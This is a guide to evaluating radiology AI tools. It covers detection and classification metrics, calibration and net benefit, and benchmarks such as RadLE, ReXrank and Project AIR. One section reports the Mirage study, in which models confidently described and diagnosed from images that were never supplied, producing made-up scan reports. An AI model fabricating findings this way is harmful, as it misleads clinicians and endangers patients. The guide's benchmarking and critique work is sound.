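Testing a tool that marks lung nodules requires counting the nodules it finds and the false marks it makes. Specificity, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (explained below) can't be used because they depend on a count of true negatives, and nobody can count all the places in a lung where there isn't a nodule.

The free-response ROC (FROC) curve avoids the problem by plotting sensitivity, the share of nodules found, against the average number of false marks per image. Suppose a test set has 200 scans, each counted as one image, with 300 nodules in total. At a low threshold the tool finds 270 nodules and makes 400 false marks, so its sensitivity is 90% at two false marks per scan. At a higher threshold it finds 240 nodules and makes 100 false marks, so its sensitivity is 80% at 0.5 false marks per scan. A radiologist can imagine working with either setting, which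 makes this curve easier to discuss than most.

The tester must also decide what counts as finding a nodule. Klontzas and colleagues say that testers typically require an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.1 or 0.5 between the tool's box and the expert's, depending on the clinical task. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the boxes are the same size but the tool's is shifted sideways by half its width, their IoU is 0.33, which counts as finding the nodule at a limit of 0.1 but as both a missed nodule and a false positive at 0.5. Two manufacturers' sensitivities are comparable only if both used the same rule and the same scans.

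### Flags on whole examinations

When a tool sorts whole examinations into diseased and healthy, the usual summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is 1 − specificity, at every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning:

AUROC = the probability that a randomly chosen diseased examination scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one

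Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Maier-Hein and colleagues make AUROC their default for comparing tools across thresholds.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women it had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but the model would then advise against extensive surgery even for a woman who almost certainly had cancer. They add that no AUROC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

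Two other summaries apply at a single threshold:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV). It uses the same formula as Dice but counts examinations instead of pixels. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the tool's flags and the truth, and ranges from −1 to 1. Klontzas and colleagues prefer both metrics to accuracy (the share of all readings that are correct) when a disease is rare. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline, also calls them particularly important for imbalanced data.

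Van Calster and colleagues advise against using both F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). They tested whether each metric is "proper", meaning that wrong probabilities can't be expected to score better than the correct ones, and whether it either leaves the harms of errors aside or weighs them correctly. Of the 32 metrics they examined, only F1 failed both tests. It ignores true negatives, so it gives errors weights that nobody chose. MCC counts true and false positives and negatives but isn't proper.

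In the ovarian data, ADNEX underestimated the women's risk. When the researchers corrected its probabilities, F1, MCC and accuracy all got worse, so a department that chose between the two versions by F1 would have kept the one that underestimated risk.

F1's defenders are right that accuracy can be misleading when a condition is rare. Klontzas and colleagues describe an approved tool that looks for unsuspected lung clots, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. Where 3% of patients have such a clot, the tool's accuracy is 95%, but its PPV is 37%, so 63% of its flags are false alarms. Its F1 is 0.53 and its MCC is 0.57. They conclude from the PPV, F1 and MCC that hospitals should not have deployed the tool.

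The numbers alone don't support that conclusion. The tool raises fewer than two false alarms for each real clot it finds. That rate may be acceptable if a flag only makes a radiologist look at the scan once more, but it is too high if radiologists follow the false flags and patients get blood thinners they don't need, as Klontzas and colleagues fear.

### Scores read as probabilities

If anyone is going to read a score as the patient's chance of disease, the department also needs to check calibration, how well stated probabilities match what happens. The most common single number is the Brier score:

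Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease

A stated probability of 80% adds 0.04 if the patient has the disease and 0.64 if not, so lower is better. But the result depends heavily on prevalence. In a screening programme where 0.6% of women have cancer, a program that gave every woman a probability of 0.6% would have a Brier score of about 0.006. That looks nearly perfect, and the program can't tell any two women apart. Van Calster and colleagues describe a scaled version that compares the tool with such a program:

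Scaled Brier score = 1 − (tool's Brier score ÷ Brier score of a program that gives everyone the prevalence)

Here 0 means no better than that program and 1 is perfect. Both versions mix calibration with the ability to separate diseased from healthy patients, so Van Calster and colleagues also want a calibration plot, which compares the predicted probabilities with the observed share of patients with disease. In their ovarian data, there were 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted, and its AUROC of 0.91 did not reveal this error.

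The main disagreement in the Metrics Reloaded group was over calibration, which the organisers had first planned to leave out. Some members doubted that metrics that measure only calibration were useful. The program that gives every woman a 0.6% risk is perfectly calibrated, because 0.6% of the women have cancer, but it can't tell patients apart. Several members wanted to rely only on proper scores such as the Brier score, which is better for a tool that also tells patients apart.

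### Sensitivity and the mix of patients

Klontzas and colleagues call sensitivity and specificity independent of prevalence, which is partly true. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the disease, so adding a thousand healthy people to the test set doesn't change it.

In a simulation reported in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) varied the ratio of positive to negative cases from 1:1 to 1:99 and found that the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) stayed constant. They drew the positive scores from the same distribution each time, so positive cases were just as easy to recognise when they were rare.

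A tool's sensitivity usually differs between groups of patients because the mix of cases differs. In an invented example, a tool flags 95% of large tumours and 70% of small ones. In a clinic for women with symptoms, 80% of the tumours are large, so its overall sensitivity is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%. In a screening programme, only 40% are large, so its sensitivity is 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 70% = 80%. Sensitivity is lower in screening because more of the tumours are small. Prevalence is also lower there, but sensitivity would still be 90% if the mix of tumours were the same.

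Specificity can change in a similar way. A tool may rarely raise false alarms on healthy lungs but often raise them on lungs with old scars. A hospital that treats many former miners will see more scars than the manufacturer's test set contained.

Klontzas and colleagues note that studies for regulatory approval often use test sets in which about half the patients have the disease, and recommend recalculating positive predictive value (PPV) with the hospital's own prevalence. The recalculation is worth doing, but the new PPV will still be too high if the study's patients had more obvious disease than the hospital's.

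### Rare disease and the precision-recall curve

Many researchers think AUROC makes tools for rare diseases look too good, and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is PPV and recall is sensitivity, so the curve shows how PPV changes as the threshold falls and the tool detects more cases. The area is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. A tool that does no better than chance has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.006 in the screening programme above, and an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the prevalence.

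Klontzas and colleagues take this view, calling AUPRC far more informative at low prevalence because the many true negatives can inflate AUROC. Maier-Hein and colleagues keep AUROC as the default but allow average precision, a way of calculating AUPRC, as an alternative. (Their text recommends it for "high class balance", which looks like a slip for imbalance.)

The main published objection comes from *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which shows mathematically how the two areas differ. For each cancer, the false positive rate is the share of healthy women the tool would flag if the threshold were set at that cancer's score.

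AUROC = 1 − average false positive rate

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false positive rate ÷ share of all women flagged)

The averages are taken over the cancers. At high thresholds the tool flags few women, so dividing by the share flagged gives more weight to false alarms among the top scores. If a developer corrects the ranking by swapping a cancer with the healthy woman just above it, AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the swap is made, while AUPRC rises more if the swap is near the top.

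McDermott and colleagues argue that AUPRC is a poor fit for screening because it emphasises high-scoring cases, while the cancers a programme misses have low scores. They recommend AUROC for screening, and AUPRC for work such as choosing molecules for expensive drug tests, where only the top candidates matter and a false positive is costly. On this account, the choice depends on which errors matter most, so the rarity of the disease is not enough to decide which metric to use.

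The second objection to AUPRC concerns fairness. In simulations with two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, optimizing a model for AUPRC mostly helped the higher-prevalence group. In the more realistic version, it made the model worse for the lower-prevalence group. A developer who selected a breast cancer tool by AUPRC might therefore neglect younger women, who have less breast cancer. The evidence from real data is weaker. It comes from four tabular datasets with no medical images, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence.

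McDermott and colleagues also traced how the preference for AUPRC spread. They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make that claim.

Richardson and colleagues defend AUROC. In one of their simulations, the same point on the ROC curve gave a PPV of 0.87 when one case in ten was positive and 0.39 when one in a hundred was. The tool separated the cases equally well in both settings, so they see the change in PPV as information about the dataset. They suggest that researchers who care mostly about the top scores could measure only the part of the area under the ROC curve where false positives are few. Van Calster and colleagues also defend AUROC but reject this partial area.

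Klontzas and colleagues published their advice a year after McDermott's preprint. They cite the preprint, but only for a general remark about comparing models. They still recommend preferring AUPRC and don't answer the argument against it.

McDermott and colleagues make the stronger argument about screening. But AUPRC may be a better fit for a triage tool that reorders the worklist while radiologists still read everything, because the main problem there is false alarms near the top. A department can record both metrics, as *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, a 2026 proposal for hospitals' own performance records, suggests. A department worried about false alarms can also check for them directly by calculating the PPV at the threshold it plans to use.

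### Two thresholds for 10,000 mammograms

In an invented example, a screening programme has 10,000 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer, and is choosing between two thresholds for the same tool. Threshold A is lower, so the tool flags more women.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 96% |
| Cancers flagged | 54 | 48 |
| Cancers missed | 6 | 12 |
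| False alarms | 994 | 398 |
| PPV | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| F1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| MCC | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Youden index | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Threshold B misses 6 more cancers than threshold A but produces about 596 fewer false alarms. AUROC can't help choose between them because both lie on the same ROC curve. Accuracy, F1 and MCC are all higher for B. But accuracy would be higher still if nobody were flagged, because that would be correct for 99.4% of the women.

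The Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, favours A. Researchers often pick the threshold with the highest Youden index, but Klontzas et al. and Van Calster et al. both warn against doing this uncritically. The index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. This programme has 60 women with cancer and 9,940 without, so one percentage point of sensitivity is 0.6 of a cancer and one point of specificity is about 99 false alarms. The index therefore treats one missed cancer as equal to about 166 false alarms, a ratio set by the prevalence rather than chosen by anyone.

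Another common practice is to require a minimum, such as 90% sensitivity. Klontzas and colleagues accept this method, but Van Calster and colleagues reject it. The example supports Van Calster and colleagues because the rule would select A whatever its specificity, even if specificity at that threshold were 60% and the tool raised 3,976 false alarms.

Raising the threshold from A to B removes the flag from about 602 women, of whom 6 (1.0%) have cancer. The programme therefore has to decide whether it would act on a 1% chance of cancer.

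### Net benefit

Net benefit puts that decision into a formula. Let p be the probability of disease at which one would be undecided about acting. At that point the expected gain from acting, p × the benefit of finding a cancer, equals the expected loss, (1 − p) × the harm of a false alarm. So one false alarm does as much harm as p ÷ (1 − p) of a found cancer does good, and

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

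where n is the number of patients. If p is 1%, the weight is 1/99, and one more cancer found is worth 99 false alarms. If p is 5%, it is worth only 19.

Multiplied by 10,000, the result is a number of cancers found, less a deduction for the false alarms:

| p | Threshold A | Threshold B | Recall everyone | Recall nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49.0 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 1% | 44.0 | 44.0 | −40.4 | 0 |
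| 2% | 33.7 | 39.9 | −142.9 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 27.1 | −463.2 | 0 |

A and B have about the same net benefit at a threshold near 1%, which means accepting about 99 false alarms to find one more cancer. A is the better choice for people who would accept more false alarms than that, and B for people who would accept fewer. At a 5% threshold, A is barely better than recalling nobody. Van Calster and colleagues consider a tool useful only if its net benefit exceeds that of both recalling everyone and recalling nobody.

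They recommend plotting net benefit across a range of reasonable values of p, a method they call decision curve analysis. If everyone's preferred p lies between 2% and 5%, they can all choose B without having to agree on an exact value.

The p in the formula reflects how decision-makers weigh false positives against missed cases. It matches the best threshold for the tool's scores only if those scores are well-calibrated probabilities. For example, clinicians often use a p of 10% for ADNEX, which means accepting up to 9 unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated. But when Van Calster and colleagues looked for the threshold that minimised total errors, weighted the same way, they got 6%, because ADNEX was underestimating the risk.

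The right p also depends on what happens to flagged and unflagged examinations, so one tool may need a different threshold in each arrangement. If a flag only sends a mammogram to a second radiologist, as the top score did in the MASAI trial, a false alarm takes some extra reading time, and one radiologist still reads the unflagged mammograms and may find a cancer the tool missed. If a flag leads straight to recall, a false alarm means an anxious wait and perhaps a biopsy. If the tool clears unflagged examinations without a radiologist reading them, a woman whose cancer it scores too low gets an all-clear.

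People have to choose p by judgement because it cannot be calculated. In Van Calster and colleagues' work on ADNEX, clinicians from several countries considered values from 5% to 40% reasonable. At 5% they would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, and at 40% only one and a half. These clinicians had similar training and were discussing the same operation, so patients and payers might well differ more. A woman who has been through a false alarm may value avoiding another quite differently from one whose sister died of breast cancer. A payer also has to consider what else the money for 596 recalls could buy.

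These groups should make the choice openly and write down the p they settled on, who took part and why. Otherwise the manufacturer's default threshold makes it for them. Klontzas and colleagues note that 0.5 is a typical default and that hospitals can't always change the threshold in approved European products. A department should therefore ask before it buys, and if the threshold is fixed, work out which values of p would justify it. (Resetting a threshold at one site needs local data and its own checks.)

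### No agreed pass mark

Neither consensus document specifies how well a tool must perform. Metrics Reloaded helps users choose suitable metrics but leaves the required score to them. ESR Essentials gives numbers for technical choices, such as the IoU at which a bounding box counts as a correct detection, but no minimum sensitivity, AUROC or Dice score for clinical use.

A universal pass mark would be hard to defend, though the lack of one is a real gap for a small practice that wants to know whether a Dice score of 0.85 is acceptable. That score could reflect a serious error in outlining a large liver, but two experts outlining a tiny nodule might agree only about that closely. Similarly, a minimum PPV of 10% would rule out threshold A, even though it is the better choice for anyone who would act on a 0.5% chance of cancer.

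Experts also disagree about which metrics to use. ESR Essentials recommends F1, MCC and AUPRC for rare disease, and Metrics Reloaded includes all three among its options. Van Calster and colleagues warn against all three, although five of the group, including Van Calster, also worked on Metrics Reloaded. The measures and plots they consider essential for tools that estimate a probability are AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the scores for patients with and without the disease.

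Klontzas and colleagues, for their part, mention the Brier score but never net benefit, so a radiologist who follows only their guide will get no formula for weighing false alarms against missed cancers. (Reports that a tool writes in free text need separate scores again.)

A department therefore has to set its own pass mark, and should do so before seeing the results. In the mammogram example, accuracy, F1 and MCC are higher for B, while the Youden index is higher for A, so anyone who already prefers one threshold can justify it with a respected metric.

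## Using benchmarks to compare tools

After choosing its metrics, a department has to decide which tools to test. Few departments have the staff to try more than two or three, so published benchmarks can help them draw up a shortlist. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases and scoring rules that anyone can use to compare tools. Many benchmarks cover research models or general-purpose chatbots that a hospital can't buy as medical devices, so the first thing to check is whether the benchmark included the product on offer.

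### How a benchmark is built

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a small benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. For the first version, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Two experienced radiologists then picked 50 cases, keeping only those with one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The cases are hard, but more clear-cut than much of a radiologist's daily work.

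That diagnosis became the label, the answer that counts as correct. The team then had to keep the cases hidden, because a model trained on a case may reproduce its answer. They searched the web for copies of the images, turned off data sharing in each chatbot and deleted each chat before moving to the next case. An exact diagnosis earned 1 point, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The leaderboard ranks the average scores.

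Public image collections are much larger and cheaper to use. The best known, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, contain chest X-rays with labels that software extracted from the radiologists' reports. Anyone who accepts the terms can download them, so developers use them for training as well as testing. Datta and colleagues also object that the collections contain mostly common diseases with obvious signs. A good score on either collection shows that a tool can do the basic job on that hospital's X-rays, which is a minimal standard for a product on sale in 2026.

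### Hard cases against radiologists

In the first RadLE results, from August 2025, four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. GPT-5 scored highest of the five models at 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. The test had only 50 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 20% to 42%, so the one-point gap between the top two models does not show that GPT-5 is more accurate.

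Those scores are now out of date. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports that the newer Gemini had reached 51% on the same benchmark by November 2025.

Gemini 3.0 Pro may not have outscored the trainees, though. When Datta and colleagues break the scores down by type of scan, the trainees get 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which averages 56% over the 50 cases. Their reported overall score is lower than all three of these figures, which is impossible for an average. The five models' breakdowns do match their overall scores, so the error seems to be in the human figures. If the trainees did average 56%, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored below them.

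The current version, RadLE 2.0, came out in mid-2026 and tested 16 models on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". At high confidence, a correct answer earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number. "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

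The maximum score is ten points per case. Suppose a model gives 120 correct and 80 wrong diagnoses, all at full confidence. It earns 1,200 points and loses 800, for a total of 400. If it had answered "I don't know" in half of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, and its accuracy was close to the radiologists'. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored best at passing uncertain cases to a human. Whether AI has caught up with radiologists on these cases therefore depends on how heavily the scoring penalises confident mistakes. The right penalty, like the right threshold, depends on whether a radiologist also reads the scan.

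The comparison with humans also depends on which humans take part. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three radiologists scored 59%, 74% and 81% on the same 80 chest X-ray cases. The model Gemma-4-26B scored 69% on the 71 cases that counted for it. Someone could truthfully report that the model beat a radiologist, although the other two radiologists scored higher than it did.

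### How generated reports are scored

Scoring is harder when a tool drafts a report, because two radiologists describing the same X-ray rarely choose the same words. The oldest method compares the draft with the radiologist's report and counts the words they share. BLEU-2, a common version, also counts pairs of neighbouring words:

BLEU-2 = length penalty × √(share of the draft's words found in the report × share of its word pairs found in the report)

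Suppose the radiologist and the tool write these sentences about a pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung that can make it collapse:

- Radiologist: There is no evidence of pneumothorax in the left lung.
- AI draft: There is evidence of pneumothorax in the left lung.

All nine words of the draft appear in the radiologist's sentence, as do seven of its eight word pairs. After a small penalty for being one word shorter, the draft scores 0.84 out of 1. A draft that read "The left lung shows no pneumothorax" would be correct but score only 0.30.

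A second method extracts the findings first and compares those. RadGraph F1 uses software that turns each report into a list of clinical items, such as an observation or a body part, and the relations between them:

RadGraph F1 = 2 × matching items ÷ (items in the draft + items in the report)

The software labels the pneumothorax as absent in the radiologist's sentence and present in the draft, so the draft doesn't match on that finding but still gets credit for the left lung. A missed collapsed lung lowers the score no more than a missed old rib fracture, and the score is less accurate if the software misreads either text. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to extract the findings when they compared report generators such as MedGemma and MAIRA-2.

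The newest metrics, including GREEN and FineRadScore, use a language model to check the draft for clinically important errors. This is closer to how a radiologist checks a trainee's report, and it should heavily penalize a missing "no". However, the language model can make mistakes. It also uses the radiologist's report as its reference standard, so it may mark a correct finding as made up if the radiologist missed it.

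### The ReXrank leaderboard

ReXrank is a public leaderboard for models that draft chest X-ray reports. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, describe a competition on it that ran from December 2024 to March 2025. It compared 24 models on three public collections and on ReXGradient, a private set of 10,000 examinations from 67 US sites. The scores are too old to rank today's models, but they show how much a ranking depends on the metric. These are five of the 24 on the private set, where higher is better in every column:

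| Model | BLEU-2 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | 1/FineRadScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 0.210 | 0.202 | 0.532 | 0.475 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.531 | 0.475 |
| MoERad-IU | 0.227 | 0.247 | 0.494 | 0.468 |
| CXRMate | 0.169 | 0.174 | 0.550 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4V | 0.075 | 0.138 | 0.497 | 0.428 |

Of the 24 models, MoERad-IU had the best BLEU-2 and RadGraph scores. Different models came first on the two metrics that use a language model as judge, with CXRMate best on GREEN and MedVersa best on FineRadScore. GPT-4V's BLEU-2 score was a third of MoERad-IU's, but its GREEN score was slightly better.

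The gap between normal and abnormal examinations is more useful to a department. MAIRA-2 drafted reports without a significant error for 92% of normal X-rays but only 42% of abnormal ones. MedVersa did best on abnormal X-rays, with 43%, but on a stricter count only 12% of its reports on abnormal X-rays were free of any error that called for action. An average over all X-rays hides this gap. MAIRA-2's figures imply an overall rate of 87% in a clinic where 90% of X-rays are normal and 67% in a hospital where half are.

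Pranav Rajpurkar, who has argued for letting AI handle some cases alone, is the senior author on this study. Its title is a fair summary of the state of report drafting in early 2025.

The two results below are newer, but they come from the models' own developers. In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) present an NVIDIA model for CT scans, released in September 2026. On CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CTs with 18 possible abnormalities, its average F1 was 0.614 when it answered questions about the abnormalities and 0.592 when software extracted them from its written reports. They caution that published CT-RATE results differ in what counts as one case, which software extracts the findings and how the scores are averaged. A buyer therefore can't choose a tool just by finding the highest F1 score across several papers.

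The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (July 2026) compares the developer's model with several competitors on mock versions of the British radiologists' exam. No general-purpose model or version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, passed a single sheet in either of the two exam formats. But the developer estimated the pass marks itself, and when its own radiologists checked them, they arrived at a much lower mark. Pass counts also don't show whether a model failed narrowly or badly, though the developer says all outside models were well below the mark in one of the formats.

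### Models that answer without the image

A model that takes both text and images may get the right answer from the text alone. The Stanford preprint *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens by removing the images.

Researchers first asked AI models 200 questions that only make sense with a picture, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, without attaching one. They call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image without any sign of doubt. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models did it 90% to 100% of the time. In responses about scans that didn't exist, GPT-5 wrote a complete chest X-ray report that reported normal findings, and Gemini-3-Pro described a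 large stroke on a brain MRI.

In a second test, they asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of missing medical image. The model diagnosed diseases far more often than it reported normal results, and the diagnoses included urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which makes the test harsher than just leaving the image out. But a hospital's software could create the same situation if it lost an image on the way to the model, and the radiologist would then receive a fluent report that wasn't based on any image.

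The researchers then ran four models on six established benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated what they call a mirage score:

Mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they had no images. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

This ratio overstates the problem, because it takes no account of luck. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Guessing gets half of them right, so a model that scored 70% with images would have a mirage score of 71% even if the text gave nothing away. The plain accuracies are more informative. The next table gives them for two benchmarks with five answer options, where guessing gets 20%. (The figures without images are calculated from the counts of correct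 answers, and the last column is explained below.)

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine), GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy), GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
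| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

Every model did much better than chance without the images. Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Their counts contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro, which scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The counts may come from a different run, but they suggest that the strongest model also made the most use of the images.

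ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Researchers took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers, without the X-rays. On the hidden test questions, it outperformed every leading model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions were written, and the hidden questions followed the same patterns as the public ones. A top score on ReXVQA is therefore no evidence that a model can read an X-ray. The result doesn't prove that other models succeed the same way, since they had no such training, and the radiologists had no chance to learn the patterns either.

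Benchmark builders already knew that a question's text can give away the answer, and some had tested for this by telling a model that the image was missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. When told to guess, GPT-5.1 did worse in 23 of 30 subjects on the general benchmark MMMU-Pro and in most categories overall. The researchers speculate that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it proceeds as if it had an image. Whatever the reason, a control that tells the model the image is missing can understate how much the text gives away.

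The proposed remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two, though Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three.

B-Clean removes too many questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right by luck on 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would discard all of those. Every model guessed wrong on the remaining questions, which is probably why GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are only useful for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even that comparison seems unreliable if one model is more likely than another to repeat its wrong guesses when given the images.

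A simpler control is enough for most purposes. The tester runs the same questions with the same prompt and no image, and reports the difference:

Gain from the image = accuracy with images − accuracy without images

AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 72% with images and 67% without. The images added only five points, so a high score on this exam is little evidence that a model can read scans. A high score without images isn't a fault in itself, since a radiologist would also get some of these questions right from the patient's history alone.

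The control matters for chatbots and report generators that receive text. The buyer of a clot detector that receives only the CT scan can skip it, because the detector gets no question from which it could guess the answer.

### Other weaknesses and their remedies

Labels taken from old reports have the same gaps as the reports. If a radiologist wrote "no change since yesterday", software that extracts labels from the report can't identify the fluid around the lung that yesterday's X-ray showed. If the report doesn't mention an old fracture, the software may record that there wasn't one. Myronenko and colleagues report that a test for Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, leaves out findings the report doesn't mention. This avoids some wrong labels, but it also drops the cases in which nobody thought to comment. They also mention a team that removed about 800 scans from CT-RATE's chest training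 data because the scans showed only the head. It is better to have several radiologists label the test cases from the images, but this is expensive, which helps explain why carefully labelled test sets are small.

Test cases can also end up in a model's training data. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, and they suspect that leaked test questions contribute to this. A private test set reduces the risk, as do cases collected after the model's release. But outsiders can't check the labels in a private set, so they have to trust whoever holds it.

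Disease is far more common in many benchmarks than in a clinic. In one of the two mock exams in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, all 25 X-rays on each sheet are abnormal, so that exam can't show whether a model wrongly reports disease in healthy patients. Merlin's test has equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each finding. Testers can report results for normal and abnormal cases separately, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that a hospital can weight them by its own disease prevalence.

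Tools that have learned the patterns of a single hospital's data score higher on that data. MoERad-IU, which led two columns of the ReXrank table, is named after IU-Xray, a small public collection. It had the best BLEU-2 score on that collection, 0.277, and one of the worst on MIMIC-CXR, 0.064. Testing at many sites helps only if hospitals can see the published results for each site. On ReXGradient, MedVersa ranked first at several sites and 17th, 19th and 20th at three others, so a hospital that chose it for its overall score might have ended up with one of the weaker models for its own patients.

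A benchmark's results can mislead whether it omits or includes the patient's clinical history. RadLE's first version gave the models an image and no history, although radiologists normally know why a doctor ordered the scan. *ReXrank* (2024) provides some history. One example gives the patient's sex and age range, lists her nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain, and says that the doctor wants to rule out free air. But such a history makes the answer easier to guess. A benchmark should therefore include the history and also report how well the model does with the history alone.

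Leaderboards can also contain plain mistakes. On 5 August 2026, the PSF-Med leaderboard (2026), which checks whether models change a yes-or-no answer when the question is reworded, published results for GPT-5.6 Sol that came from the much smaller GPT-5-mini. Its maintainers corrected them two days later. They also disclose that earlier scripts had set every correct answer to "yes", so a model that always said yes would have looked perfect. In the published ReXrank scores for MIMIC-CXR, two different models, CXRMate and CXRMate-RRG24, have identical values on seven of the eight metrics but differ on every other collection, which looks like a copying error. The PSF-Med maintainers deserve some credit for keeping a public record of their mistakes, and a leaderboard that lists no corrections isn't necessarily more accurate.

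### Project AIR: commercial products side by side

Project AIR in the Netherlands comes closest to what a buyer needs. It runs AI products that regulators have already cleared on the same images from several hospitals and compares their results with those of radiologists and trainees. Its researchers point out that hospitals rarely have the staff or money to do this before buying a product, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI*.

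*Comparison of commercial AI software performance for radiograph* (2024) used X-rays from seven Dutch hospitals. It tested two products that estimate bone age, a measure of a child's skeletal maturity, from hand X-rays, and seven that look for lung nodules on chest X-rays. Four of the seven nodule products did better than the human readers. The products for each task analysed the same X-rays under the same rules, so buyers can compare them directly, which they can't do using the manufacturers' brochures alone.

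For bone age, the study used two measures that answer different questions. Correlation shows whether the tool puts the children in the right order, and the root mean square error shows how far off its estimates are:

Root mean square error = √(average of (tool's estimate − reference)²)

A tool that overestimated every child's bone age by exactly 12 months would have a correlation of 1 with the correct bone ages, but a doctor deciding whether a child's growth is delayed would care about the 12-month error.

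The main weakness is that manufacturers could choose whether to take part, and only nine of the 17 eligible products were included. Manufacturers who expected a poor result had good reason to decline. A buyer considering one of the missing products should ask its manufacturer why it didn't take part, though a product's absence doesn't prove that it is bad.

The study is also dated, because the researchers invited products on the market between June and November 2022, and the software on sale in 2026 may be several versions newer. Project AIR keeps the bone-age results on a public leaderboard, where buyers can at least check which products are listed. For most other tasks, buyers will struggle to find an independent comparison like this, and the evidence will come from the manufacturer.

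### From a benchmark to a shortlist

A department can work through any published result in the same order:

1. Find the exact product and version in the results. A score for an older version, or for a research model that a product builds on, is only a reason to ask for the current figures.
2. Check that the task matches. A tool that scored well at naming a rare disease on a single image may be poor at finding a small nodule in a whole chest CT.
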